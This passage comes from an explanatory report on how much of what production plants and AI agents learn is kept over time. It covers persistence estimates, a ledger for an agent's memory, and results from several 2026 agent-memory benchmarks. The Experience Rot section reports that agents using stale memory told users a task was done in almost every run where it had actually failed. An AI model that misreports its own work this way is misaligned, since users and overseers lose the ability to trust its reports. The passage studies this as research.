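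A recovery in output can help distinguish the effect of fixed hours from lost knowledge. The effect of fixed hours disappears as soon as the plant is back to four planes a month. Lost knowledge returns gradually, and with a persistence of 0.96, half of the shortfall in the knowledge stock would remain after 17 months. This test requires a slump followed by a recovery, and many production programs end without recovering.

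The pizza estimate is especially vulnerable to this problem. With a weekly persistence of 0.83, the knowledge stock is little more than a weighted total of the last several weeks' sales. Busy weeks tend to follow one another, and a store that needs a minimum staff at all times makes more pizzas per staffed hour when it is busy. High recent sales would therefore coincide with low costs even if nobody learned or forgot anything. Including the current week's sales in the equation removes much of this effect, but it does not help if managers take a few weeks to adjust staffing to demand.

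A change of product can look like forgetting, as it may have in the shipyards, but it can also hide forgetting. If a study accounts for each new model with a separate step in cost, as Watkins did, and a new model arrives during a slump, that step can absorb a real loss of knowledge. This is one reason to treat the two tank estimates of full retention as finding no sign of forgetting, rather than as proof that none occurred.

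Slumps cause other problems too. A company that loses orders lays people off, moves others to unfamiliar jobs and may fall out with its suppliers, and its best engineers may look for work elsewhere. For much of the 1970s, Lockheed depended on loans that the US government had guaranteed. Some of these problems cause forgetting and others only happen at the same time, and monthly labor figures for one plant can't be used to tell them apart. Watkins suggests that depreciation models may suit plants where the production process is changing quickly, while the ordinary learning curve suits stable ones. This is plausible and would reconcile several of the results, but Watkins offered it as an untested hypothesis.

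The published figures run from almost total loss within a year to no loss at all, and the two ends are the least secure. Even very high turnover can't explain a loss as fast as the pizza figure, and the tank figures come from prices with many adjustments. For an established producer with a fairly stable product, a reasonable range for persistence is about 0.94 to 1 a month, so between half and all of the stock of knowledge would survive an idle year. The L-1011 is toward the bottom of that range. Faster loss is believable where the know-how is held mostly by people who soon leave, or where a redesign makes much of it irrelevant. When applying these numbers elsewhere, including to AI agents, it is better to consider where the knowledge is stored and what can remove it than to rely on an average across industries.

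## How can one measure whether an agent's gains last?

A developer can measure what an AI agent's accumulated state is worth by copying the agent, deleting everything it has accumulated from one of the copies, and giving both the same tasks. The difference between their scores is what the state is worth that day, and repeating the comparison months later shows how much of that value is left. Economists had to infer the value of a shipyard's experience from its monthly output, because nobody could run the same yard again with a workforce that had never built a ship.

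### Net gain, gross gain and retained share

Let P(M, S) be the average score of base model M with agent state S on a fixed set of tasks, and P(M, ∅) the score of the same model with no state. The net gain at time t is:

N(t) = P(M_t, S_t) − P(M_t, ∅)

Both terms use whichever base model the agent runs on at time t, so a model upgrade changes both of them. The gross gain adds up the improvement from each update, measured at the time of the update on the tasks it was meant to improve:

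G(t) = Σ w_u · (score after update u − score before update u)

The weight w_u is the share of all tasks that the update was aimed at. If an update raises an agent's score on furniture tickets from 40% to 80%, and a fifth of all tickets are about furniture, it adds 8 points. The retained share is then:

R(t) = N(t) / G(t)

If the agent has kept everything, R is 100%. It can be higher if learning one kind of task also helps with others, and it is negative if the agent would do better without its state.

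Some researchers already record the figures needed for this calculation. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) gives every update to an agent's prompts and skills two scores, the gain on the current task and the average change on earlier tasks. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) does much the same for a coding agent that returns to the same families of bugs. The sum of the first score over many updates approximates the gross gain. The second score shows interference or, occasionally, the opposite, when a new skill improves performance on earlier tasks.

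### A worked ledger

This example returns to the shop's refund agent and uses invented numbers. The agent keeps everything it learns in written notes. Every month the shop tests the agent's base model with and without the notes on the same set of tickets, graded against the current rules. When tracking begins, the model gets 50% of the tickets right without the notes and 56% with them. The agent has lost nothing so far, so its net and gross gains are both 6 points.

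| Event | Score with notes | Score without notes | Change in net gain | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | 56 | 50 | | 6 |
| Agent writes notes on couriers' tracking numbers | 66 | 50 | +10 | 16 |
| Agent writes notes on furniture | 74 | 50 | +8 | 24 |
| Furniture notes crowd out clothing notes in searches (interference) | 69 | 50 | −5 | 19 |
| Shop shortens the returns period, and the old note is now wrong (staleness) | 66 | 50 | −3 | 16 |
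| Agent writes a checklist for blurry receipts | 70 | 50 | +4 | 20 |
| Shop moves to a new base model (obsolescence) | 80 | 76 | −16 | 4 |
| Closing balance | 80 | 76 | | 4 |

The gross gain is 6 + 10 + 8 + 4 = 28 points. Just before the upgrade, the agent had a net gain of 20 points, so it had retained 71% of the gross gain. After the upgrade, it retained 4 points, or 14%.

The upgrade raised the score with notes by 10 points and the score without notes by 26, so the net gain fell by 16 points. Someone who saw only the scores with notes, which rose from 56 to 80, might credit all 24 points to experience, when experience now contributes 4.

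Suppose the next base model scores 86% both with and without the notes. The score with the notes has now risen from 56% to 70% to 80% to 86%, while the net gain from the notes has gone from 6 points to 20 to 4 to zero. The newest model can work out everything in the notes for itself, so the shop could delete them without customers noticing a difference.

A single retained share therefore mixes two different kinds of loss. Separate figures for the old and new base models are more informative. Here the notes still add 20 points to the old model, so any loss from interference and staleness happened before the upgrade. Reporting both figures requires keeping the old model available for testing, which may be difficult if a vendor withdraws it.

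### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) measured net gains for twelve combinations of model and memory method. The benchmark covers six domains: software engineering, radio-spectrum monitoring, epidemiology, database querying, poker and sales forecasting. Each task is a sequence of 12 to 120 problems that share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or the habits of a poker opponent. An agent that works out the structure should do better on later problems.

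In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews whose tables have obscure names. Electronics prices are in cents, while the other departments' prices are in dollars. For each question the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries. A correct answer earns the fraction of those queries that it didn't use, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The researchers run each system once with its history and once with a reset before every problem, then subtract. To compare tasks with different scales, they divide by the room for improvement:

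normalized gain = (average with history − average with resets) / (maximum − average with resets)

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, earned 22.1 points out of 40 on this task with its history and 8.2 with resets. The gain was 13.9 points out of a possible 31.8, or 43.6%.

After question 20, the database is changed to make some of the agent's knowledge out of date. The electronics table gets a new column with updated prices but keeps the old one, so an agent that relies on its memory will get a plausible but outdated number. Another table is renamed, and 30% of the old timestamps for musical instruments disappear. But the published gain combines questions from before and after the change, so it shows that experience helped overall, not how much of the early gain survived.

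Averaged over all six domains, the best result came from the simplest method, which is to keep the full history in the context window. These are some of the results:

| Memory method | Model | Normalized gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Mem0 (extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
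| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
| ACE (updates a playbook after each problem) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems. The GPT-5.4 results fairly clearly support this for the notepad and ACE, but not for Mem0, which had the same gain as full history at the same cost. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, the test's public leaderboard, the figures are slightly different and Mem0 is ahead, at 22.4% against 18.9%. In late November 2026 the leaderboard still listed only the original twelve systems, so these results are for models from the first months of the year.

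The margins of error are also too narrow, because they reflect only the runs with history. The researchers ran most systems five times with history but only once with resets. On the software task, five systems that all used GPT-5.4 scored between 8.1 and 10.0 out of 19 with resets. That spread may be chance or may come from differences in set-up, but it affects how the systems rank by gain. ACE scored higher than Mem0 with history, 11.6 against 11.1, but gained only about half as much because its score with resets was also higher.

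A net gain can also be negative. In the poker task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 115 big blinds over 120 hands with a notepad, but 317 when it was reset before every hand. To allow for this, the knowledge-stock equation would need an extra term for harmful memory.

The winning method's gains exist only in the context window, so they end with the session unless someone saves the history and loads it again. The benchmark doesn't test this drawback. Its longest sequence is 120 hands of poker, far less than months of work, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes that older material takes up space and weakens the model's attention as a history grows. The 25.4% is an average over a run, including the first problems, when there was nothing to remember, so it is weak evidence of how much would be left a month later.

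To see whether gains outlast a change in the task, Asawa and colleagues also calculated how much of each system's gain came from the first problem after each change. Full history with GPT-5.4 and ACE showed almost no gain on these problems, while the notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best. This measure relies on very few problems. In the database task it uses only questions 1 and 21, and the agent has nothing to retain at question 1. The poker task contains a better test of retention, because the agent plays one opponent for 20 hands, another for 30, and then the first again. Comparing the agent's gain when the first opponent returns with its gain at the end of their first meeting would show how much it had kept.

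### The Continual Learning Exam

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), published in October, resembles office work more closely. More than fifty professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each of which has five levels. In one task, the agent works for a team whose chip uses an old processor design. It first lists the processor designers' later bug fixes that matter to the team, then uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, and in the last level writes the notice of known faults for customers. An agent has to pass each level to reach the next, and the levels it never reaches count as failures.

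The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, cleared 42.2% of the 600 levels with one attempt at each, and 47.7% when it could revise its work once after receiving feedback on a failure. Across 17 combinations of model and harness (the software that runs the model and manages its memory), feedback and revision raised the score by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

All of these systems kept their memories from task to task in every run. The 47.7% is therefore a score with state, like those in the left-hand column of the ledger, and there is no score without state to subtract from it. According to the paper, measuring the contribution of retained knowledge would take a separate matched run with a reset before each task. Until someone does that run, the net gain could be large, zero or negative.

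The 5.3 points do not isolate the effect of any lessons the agent carried forward, because they also include the effects of a second attempt and of the feedback. An agent that forgot everything between tasks would also benefit from a second attempt. One system did slightly worse with the extra attempt, clearing 10.0% of levels instead of 11.3%, which shows how much two complete runs can differ.

An agent's pass rate can also rise from level to level without any learning, because the tasks that remain at later levels are the ones it was good at from the start. With feedback, the median system passed level 2 on 55% of the tasks where it had passed level 1, and level 5 on 80% of those where it had passed level 4. The paper warns against treating such a rise as evidence of learning.

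Adding an erased run would require deciding what to erase. Files and application records stay in place between the levels of a task, and in 88 of the 120 tasks the later instructions or grading criteria refer to files from earlier levels. An agent with no memory could still open its own old report and learn from it. A reset before each task would leave these files and records in place between levels and measure only what carries over from one task to the next. A reset before each level would also measure what carries over between levels, but researchers would first have to decide whether the old report is part of the agent or part of its environment.

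*SCLATE* (2026) shows that the measured gain depends on what the copy used for comparison is allowed to keep. It tests ten set-ups on each of ten models over 346 rounds of work. Every set-up with memory beat the same harness without any. But many harnesses already keep their own notes, and compared with those notes, adding a separate memory system lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases.

### A protocol for estimating persistence

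None of these experiments yields a λ for an agent over weeks or months. To estimate one, a developer could start with an agent that has just learned something, save its state, and make three copies. The first copy has its state erased. The second keeps its state but sits idle. The third keeps its state and goes on working and updating. After some months, all three take the original tests again. With invented numbers:

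| Copy | Score at the start | Score after six months | Net gain after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | 50 | 50 | |
| Idle | 70 | 66 | 16 |
| Still updating | 70 | 62 | 12 |

If the gain shrinks by the same proportion every month, then after n months N(n) = N(0) · λ^n, and so:

λ = (N(n) / N(0))^(1/n)

The net gain began at 20 points. For the idle copy, λ is (16/20)^(1/6), or 0.96 a month. For the updating copy, it is (12/20)^(1/6), or 0.92. Stored files don't decay, so if the base model is the same, the idle copy loses ground only through staleness, because the world has changed. The updating copy also goes stale, so the difference between the two copies is the net effect of updating, which includes both the harm from interference and any benefit from correcting stale notes. David and Brachet's ambulance study used a similar subtraction to separate skill decay from staff departures.

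This λ describes the gain in performance, not the knowledge stock behind it, so a value of 0.96 for an agent does not mean the same thing as the 0.96 Benkard estimated for Lockheed.

The erased copy has to retake the test every time, even though it has nothing to forget, because its score will change if the vendor has quietly changed the model or if the tasks have become easier for some other reason. How to erase knowledge depends on where the agent stores it. For written memory, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* suggests testing the agent separately with writing turned off, with reading turned off, and with the store emptied. Comparing the results shows whether the problem is in what the agent records or in what it looks up. For fine-tuned weights, the developer has to restore the original weights, and for knowledge held in context, starting a new session is enough.

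Repeated testing can teach the agent. If it makes notes on the test tickets in March, it will do better on them in June because of those notes, not its earlier experience. Each test should therefore use a temporary copy of the agent, which the developer deletes afterwards. Using new variants of the old tasks also helps, since an agent can pass an identical test by looking up its previous answer.

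Alongside the scores, the developer should log each update, rule change, software release and change of base model. Elapsed time and intervening work are different causes of loss, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends varying them separately. A log also makes it possible to trace whether a loss occurred because the agent deleted the relevant note, failed to find it, ignored it, or followed it with a bad result. Planting stale notes measures their harm more directly. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) inserts outdated and contradictory records into agents' memories at known rates, so the researchers know which entries are wrong. When the base model changes, the developer should separately compare the old and new models, testing each with and without the accumulated state.

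Two test dates are not enough, because the rate of loss may not be constant. *Route to Remember* (2026) reports, for one method of storing memories, that accuracy fell from 59.9% on new questions to 39.0% on questions of age 20. If accuracy had kept falling by the same proportion, it would have been 7% by age 100, but it was 32.6%. The curve seems to level off at about a third. Most of the remaining accuracy, though, comes from questions where the right response is to decline to answer, which the model kept doing. On questions that required remembering something, accuracy fell much further, in two categories to zero. Raw scores can therefore make knowledge look more durable than it is. Testing a copy of the agent with its memory erased would show how much of the remaining accuracy depends on memory.

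*ForgetBench* (2026) reports a half-life, the age at which retention first drops to half its initial level. This measure does not assume a constant rate of decline and works for any shape of curve, but when scores are noisy, one low score by chance can make the half-life too short.

If repeated tests of the same agent vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, it takes about ten runs for each score to show that the idle copy, whose true λ is 0.96, loses anything. With one run for each score, the 95% interval for λ goes from about 0.86 to 1.08. At 0.86, five-sixths of the gain would be gone within a year, and above 1 the gain would be growing, so the experiment would settle almost nothing. With ten runs, the interval narrows to between 0.93 and just under 1, which is barely enough to rule out no loss.

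A paired test gives each version of an agent the same tasks and counts those on which the outcomes differ, which makes better use of the same number of runs. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) criticizes earlier work on memory systems for reporting results from separate runs, where differences between the runs can hide or imitate an effect. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) used paired tests on 100 household tasks in a text-based simulation. One memory method solved every task that the agent without memory solved, plus eleven more. If memory made no difference, a result this one-sided would occur about once in a thousand trials. The differences between the memory methods, however, were too small to distinguish from noise. Measuring how much memory is lost is more like comparing two memory methods than comparing memory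 with no memory, because both versions have memory and one is only somewhat worse.

### Why the highest score is the wrong starting point

Measuring decline from an agent's best score can make it seem to forget when it hasn't, because the highest score is usually due partly to luck that doesn't repeat. Suppose an agent's true score is 60 every month for ten months, and the same model without its state always scores 50. If the agent's test results vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the ten will average 64.6, about 4.6 points above the true score. A researcher who takes that result as the starting point will see a gain of 14.6 points shrink to 10. Spread over nine months, this gives a λ of 0.96, even though the agent has forgotten nothing.

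Comparing a yard's last Liberty ship with its record ship raised the same problem. A common measure of forgetting in AI research makes the same kind of comparison. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, train a model on 100 tasks in sequence and retest all the earlier tasks after each one. They measure forgetting as the drop from each task's best accuracy at any point to its accuracy at the end. This baseline is useful because a model sometimes improves on an old task while learning a new one, and a fixed starting point would miss the later loss of that improvement. But the best score may include a few points of luck, which hardly matter when a model loses nearly everything but may account for the whole measured drop when the true loss is small.

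Zhang and colleagues also report the average accuracy on each task immediately after the model learns it. This is a better starting point because the researcher fixes the date in advance and can't choose it by looking at the scores. A retained share makes sense only for an agent that learned something, so researchers have reason to drop the cases where the first test showed no gain. This can reintroduce selection bias, because some of the remaining cases will have shown a gain only by luck, and their scores will tend to fall on the next test. Researchers can avoid this by using one test to decide which cases to include and a second, fresh test to measure the starting gain.

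Gross gain is especially prone to this error because developers usually keep an update only if it seems to have helped. With the same 3 points of noise in each test, a useless update will appear to help half the time, and counting only the apparent improvements adds an average of 1.7 points to the gross gain for every useless update tried. After twenty such updates, the gross gain would be about 34 points and the net gain zero. The retained share would also be zero, so the agent would appear to have forgotten everything it learned when it had never learned anything. Testing each accepted update again and recording only the second result removes the error.

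## Do the memories agents write keep their value?

In many experiments, agents' notes lose much of their value within a few hundred tasks, even though text in a file doesn't fade and could in principle stay useful for years. Some of the loss happens because agents replace accurate records with vague or mistaken ones when they edit their notes, and some because the tools that the notes describe change. Agents that keep their original records, or edit their notes more carefully, have often maintained their gains for as long as researchers followed them.

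### From attempts to notes

When an agent finishes a task, the software around it has a full record of what the agent saw, each action it took and, usually, whether it succeeded. The agent can store this raw record and load it when a similar task arrives, or it can have a language model extract a lesson from the record and store that instead.

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two widely used memory methods. Agent Workflow Memory summarizes successful attempts as step-by-step workflows and shows the agent all of them on every later task. ReasoningBank also draws on failures, writes more general advice, and shows the agent only the notes that best match the new task. In other systems, a model merges new experience into the old lessons after each task or batch of tasks, so the latest version is partly a summary of earlier summaries. Researchers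 call this consolidation.

A lesson is shorter than a raw record and may apply to tasks that look different, but Ding and colleagues point out that a summary can drop the exact date or identifier that a later action needs. Repeated rewriting can degrade a lesson further. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the notes of an agent working in a simulated science lab. After ten rounds of rewriting, two of the ten entries were word-for-word copies of two others. After twenty rounds, one entry began "Some paint-mixing tasks MAY BE NECESSARY to use the exact color ingredients", without naming the tasks or the colors.

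### Nineteen solved puzzles

The main experiment in that paper uses puzzles made of colored grids. The solver sees several pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and writes a program that applies it. Zhang and colleagues chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. They then gave it the correct solutions, had it write lessons from those puzzles, and tested it on the same puzzles again. Because the source material was correct, any harm had to come from how the model turned it into lessons.

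In one condition, the model read all 19 puzzles together and wrote its lessons in a single pass. With those lessons it still solved 18 or 19 puzzles (the paper gives both figures). When it instead updated the lessons after each puzzle and went through the whole set ten times, it solved ten puzzles.

According to the body of the paper, GPT-5.4 still solved 54% of the puzzles and failed 46%. The abstract mistakenly gives 54% as the share it failed. The figure in the paper's graph is 52.6%, which is 10 out of 19.

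The starting score of 100% is misleading too, because the researchers chose puzzles that had already been solved. When they repeated the experiment ten times, the one-pass lessons averaged 70.0% and the continually updated ones 55.8%. Much of the apparent fall from 100% may therefore be due to lucky initial solutions that didn't repeat. The 14-point gap between the two methods is more reliable, because both were tested on the same puzzles and the gap is about four times its standard error.

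A larger set, the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory, gives clearer evidence of damage. The model averaged 58.5% on them with no memory, 55.1% after the first round of updates and 38.5% after the tenth. The no-memory figure may be slightly too high, because the same runs seem to have been used to select the puzzles, but the fall between the first and tenth rounds doesn't depend on it. By the tenth round, the model failed 13 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs. If it had an even chance of solving a puzzle, it would fail ten times in a row only about once in a thousand.

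Those results concern puzzles the model could already solve. On new puzzles of the same kinds, GPT-5.4 scored 38.6% without memory, and lessons did help. The table shows the net gain, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs:

| How often the model updated its lessons | After 100 puzzles | After 200 | After 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every puzzle | 13.2 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| After every 8 puzzles | −0.2 | 14.0 | 9.2 |
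| After every 32 puzzles | 17.6 | 11.8 | 20.4 |

Raw records of the solutions gave a net gain of 38.0 points and showed no decline. Lessons that the model rewrote after every puzzle ended with a gain about an eighth as large. Lessons it updated every 32 puzzles ended with a gain more than half as large, which was higher than where they began. No row falls by a steady proportion, so a single λ would describe these memories poorly. The number of rewrites seems to matter more than the age of the knowledge.

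Longer prompts don't explain the damage. When Zhang and colleagues padded prompts with unhelpful puzzles, adding up to about 790,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), accuracy fell by less than four points.

### How good records become bad lessons

In a simulated online store, the gain from memory disappeared as the number of workflows grew. An agent with workflows from eight past shopping trips succeeded on 64% of 50 new trips. With workflows from 128 trips, it succeeded on 20%, the same rate as with no memory. One workflow led the agent to keep clicking "Next" through pages of results when it should have clicked "Buy Now", and deleting that workflow raised the success rate. Other models did better in the same store. GPT-5-mini earned an average reward of 59 out of 100 with workflows and 39 without memory. With raw records, its average was between 41 and 63, depending on how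 many records it was given.

Zhang and colleagues trace bad lessons to three mechanisms, the first of which is wrong grouping. Their puzzles belong to six families. In one family, for example, the rule applies to the largest objects, and in another it applies to objects inside a frame. When the model had to write lessons from every eight new examples, it often merged different families into one lesson. It could sort them correctly when it was allowed to choose what to keep, but it took 568 examples before its store covered all six.

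Rewriting can also remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. In a simulated household, some tasks require the agent to move an object and others require it to clean the object first. Lessons from one kind of task misled the agent on the other when they were written too generally. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* reports a similar problem with a repair rule, which helped when the agent retrieved it only for the matching family of tasks but caused losses when retrieved for every task.

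The remaining mechanism is overfitting, which happens when the examples are too similar. After repeated updates on puzzles from one family, the agent still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Its lesson described the puzzles it had seen instead of the rule behind them.

All of this is interference, but it doesn't have to erase the earlier knowledge. The agent may still have a confidently worded lesson about a type of puzzle, and that lesson may be false. When the researchers used an automatic method to find a better prompt for an agent with damaged memory, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The new prompt told the model to treat its stored strategies as tentative and ignore them if they conflicted with its own reasoning.

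### Four agents over 400 steps

The agents in these experiments had to follow fixed rules for updating memory. Zhang and colleagues also gave four models a general coding agent's software and let them inspect, revise and delete their memories as they saw fit. Each model took the same test of 50 puzzles at intervals:

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps | Gain at peak | Net gain at end | Share of peak gain left |
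|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% | 2 | −10 | Negative |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% | 12 | −10 | Negative |

The gain at the peak only approximates the gross gain. It could be too low, because it leaves out improvements that the agent lost before the peak or made after it. It probably also includes some luck, as highest scores usually do. With 50 puzzles, each puzzle is worth two points, and a score has a standard error of about six or seven points. Claude Sonnet 5's fall from 58% to 48% is five puzzles, which chance alone could produce.

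All four also had to finish at or below their peaks, since a final score can't be higher than the highest score. The paper uses the same measure, the drop from peak to final score, for seven published memory systems, where it ranges from zero to 50 points. The largest drops are too big to be luck, but the small ones are little evidence of a real decline.

Comparing the final score with the score without memory avoids this selection. After 400 steps of experience, the four models score an average of 3 points lower than they do without memory, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Claude Sonnet 5 may have kept a real benefit, and memory may have harmed two of the others.

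### When the tool changes and the note doesn't

A note can also become harmful without being edited. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a calendar, a task list and a mail client in pairs of versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar stores participants in a field called "attendees" and the other in a field called "guests". An agent completed a task on one version and then received a similar request, sometimes after the service had silently switched to the other version. After a switch, the calendar still accepted calls that used the old field name and returned the usual confirmation, but it saved the event without participants.

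Real services have similar traps. Priority 1 is the highest in some places and the lowest in others across the reference documentation of Todoist, a to-do app, and two connectors that let agents use it. Xu and colleagues tested changes of this kind with six models, using documentation that gave the range of a number but not its meaning. Agents succeeded 63% of the time with no experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. Compared with having no experience, the same kind of memory raised the success rate by 37 percentage points before the change and lowered it by 40 points afterward.

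This problem is staleness rather than forgetting. After the change, every agent with outdated experience used the old meaning in its first attempt, which required remembering it. In other tests, the second request depended on a fact from the first, such as who was on a review panel. Agents with outdated experience still included the right details in 95% to 100% of runs, but often sent them in the old format.

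More outdated experience made the problem worse. When the documentation was complete, agents succeeded 46% of the time after one outdated task, 33% after three, and 26% after ten. This contradicts the knowledge-stock equation, in which ten tasks' worth of experience is always better than one.

The agents failed because they stopped checking. When the meaning of a number changed and complete documentation was available, inexperienced agents looked it up in 70% of runs. Experienced agents looked things up in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. One noticed that a field had vanished from the tool's definition but used it anyway, reasoning: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." The agents told the user that the task was done in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation and in 92% of failed runs with incomplete documentation, so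 a company that judged its agents by these reports would see almost no loss in performance.

How quickly such a memory loses its expected value depends on how often tools change. Suppose that a tool has a 5% chance of changing each month and that the agent gets no new experience in the meantime. Using the results for incomplete documentation, the expected net gain after n months is:

N(n) = 37 · 0.95^n − 40 · (1 − 0.95^n) = 77 · 0.95^n − 40

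The expected gain from a memory starts at 37 points, falls to 17 after six months and about 2 after a year, and is about −18 after two years. It keeps falling toward −40, whereas a knowledge stock with no new additions falls toward zero. If the documentation is complete, the gain starts smaller because a newcomer can look up the answer. In that case, the expected gain for changes in what a number means reaches zero after four or five months.

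The 5% figure is invented, and the experiment was designed to make changes hard to notice. Many real changes produce an error message, which would give the agent a reason to look again. Xu and colleagues did not test changes that produce error messages.

### Memories that held their value

Other studies have found gains that last. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave blocks of 50 tasks to agents running on Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each block had a different kind of task, and the agents were retested on separate tasks after every block. Across four sequences of blocks, all three methods tried ended with an average net gain: 3.7 points for rewriting the agent's prompt, 2.5 for retrieving stored notes and 1.4 for editing the agent's whole workspace. Because the timing of the tests was fixed, these figures don't come from selecting the point where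 the agents scored highest.

How much of a gain survived depended on what came next. In one sequence, the agent first learned to ask users for missing details, then worked on tasks where users had supplied everything and needless questions lowered its score. In another, it moved from science experiments to unrelated work with software tools and databases. The table gives the gain on the first kind of task right after its block and again at the end:

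| Method | Asking for details, then conflicting tasks | Science, then unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved notes | 12.5, then 4.5 | 1.9, then 5.3 |
| Rewritten prompt | 15.5, then 2.5 | 4.7, then 7.5 |
| Edited workspace | 9.5, then 11.5 | 8.9, then 4.4 |

Three of the six gains grew after the agent moved on to other tasks. The rewritten prompt kept only 16% of its gain when the later tasks required the opposite behavior, but it improved on science while the agent was learning something else.

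Memory has also kept its value over longer sequences of tasks. The agent in *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its history in layers but keeps the original messages so that it can go back for details. Its accuracy on medical diagnosis was still rising between the 150th and 300th tasks, and it made smaller gains at choosing software tools. In both sequences, it was more accurate in the second half than in the first, at about 10% lower cost per task. *MemGuard* (2026) reports that an agent whose memory store was never reset increased its lead over an agent without memory as it did more web tasks.

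Both studies plot accuracy over all tasks so far, which can keep rising after learning has stopped. For example, an agent that solves 60% of its first 50 tasks and 80% of all later ones stops improving at task 50, but its accuracy over all tasks so far still rises from 73% after 150 tasks to 77% after 300. The curves are therefore better evidence that memory didn't collapse than that learning continued. *AdMem (2026)* also finds a lasting benefit, but it repeats the same set of tasks several times without resetting memory, so some of the benefit may come from remembering earlier answers.

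*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports both decline and lasting gains. When an agent stored a lesson after each attempt and never merged or removed any, its performance rose at first, then fell below that of an agent without memory. In the paper's own method, the agent tries each task several times and compares the attempts. It writes a lesson only if something went wrong, and states when the lesson applies. If a new lesson conflicts with an old one, the system replaces the old entry and leaves the rest untouched. With this method, the agent kept its gains. With GPT-5.6 Sol, success rose from 64.2% to 72.9% on web tasks and from 81.5% to 88.5% on software bugs, though the method requires several attempts per task.

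Storing everything failed here because Song and colleagues' agent kept conclusions drawn from single attempts, some of which had succeeded for the wrong reasons, so some of the stored lessons were mistaken. The raw records that did so well on the puzzles contained correct solutions.

Average results can also hide uneven benefits. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) mixed tasks from six benchmarks. GPT-5.4's average score rose from 45.8% to 50.4% with one memory method and fell to 42.4% with another. Nearly all of the rise came from one benchmark, on telephone-company support, where scores also varied greatly between runs. On the other five benchmarks combined, memory changed the score by less than half a point.

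The order of tasks also matters. Ye and colleagues found that ReasoningBank raised success on web tasks by 1.5 points in the benchmark's usual order, a gain that could be chance, but lowered it by 4.5 points when they shuffled the tasks. The usual order begins with easier tasks, so the agent's first notes come from work it can do well. Users of a newly deployed agent may not start with easy requests.

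### What the remedies cost

Keeping raw records is the simplest protection against bad rewriting. In the simulated household, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 91% of tasks with raw records, 75% with the best of three lesson-writing methods and 52% with no memory. But raw records take up a lot of space. A set of 400 puzzles with solutions took up about 250,000 tokens, so about 1,600 puzzles would fill a million-token context window, and the model would have to process all that text on every new task. Showing the model only 16 household records saved space but lowered success to 77%. Lessons can also work better than raw records. On a test involving everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with one set of lessons, 66% with all the raw records and 68% with neither.

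An agent that writes lessons can do so in less damaging ways. Zhang and colleagues varied the rules for an agent that updated its memory after every puzzle. It scored 43% when it could rewrite old entries, 50% when it could only add new ones, and 64% when it could add and delete but not rewrite. When it could only add, and couldn't see its old entries while writing, it scored 70%. The paper identifies rewriting as the most damaging step, but the default score varied by almost seven points between runs, so the difference between 43% and 50% may be chance. The larger improvements came from allowing deletion and from hiding old entries, which kept old mistakes out of new lessons. Hiding them also kept the agent from spotting duplicates, and in a version with batches of eight, its memory grew to nearly five times as many entries and overflowed the context window.

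Updating in larger batches, which did well on the puzzles, has little downside except delay. Anthropic's scheduled "dreaming" is a commercial version of this idea. Developers can have it apply the changes automatically or review them first, which takes time but could catch a lesson that no longer states when it applies. Giving the model that writes the notes better information also helps, but only partly. Ye and colleagues found agents advising themselves to use programming interfaces in an environment where they could only use a browser. Describing the environment and the grading criteria more fully recovered 31% of the loss caused by shuffling the tasks.

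None of this prevents staleness, and raw records may make it worse. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a silent change lowered agents' scores by 53 points when they had the original conversation, but by 27 when they had only their own note about it. Agents working from a note consulted the documentation more often. A developer who keeps raw records to avoid bad rewriting therefore has more reason to make the agent check that the records still apply.

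Telling agents that a service had changed raised their success rate only from 46% to 50%. Telling them to read the documentation raised it to 99% when the instruction was next to the request, but lowered it to 29% when the instruction was in their general instructions, where they followed it on the first task and then ignored it. Even next to the request, the instruction had almost no effect when the documentation lacked the answer, and it increased model calls by about a quarter when the agents' experience was still valid.

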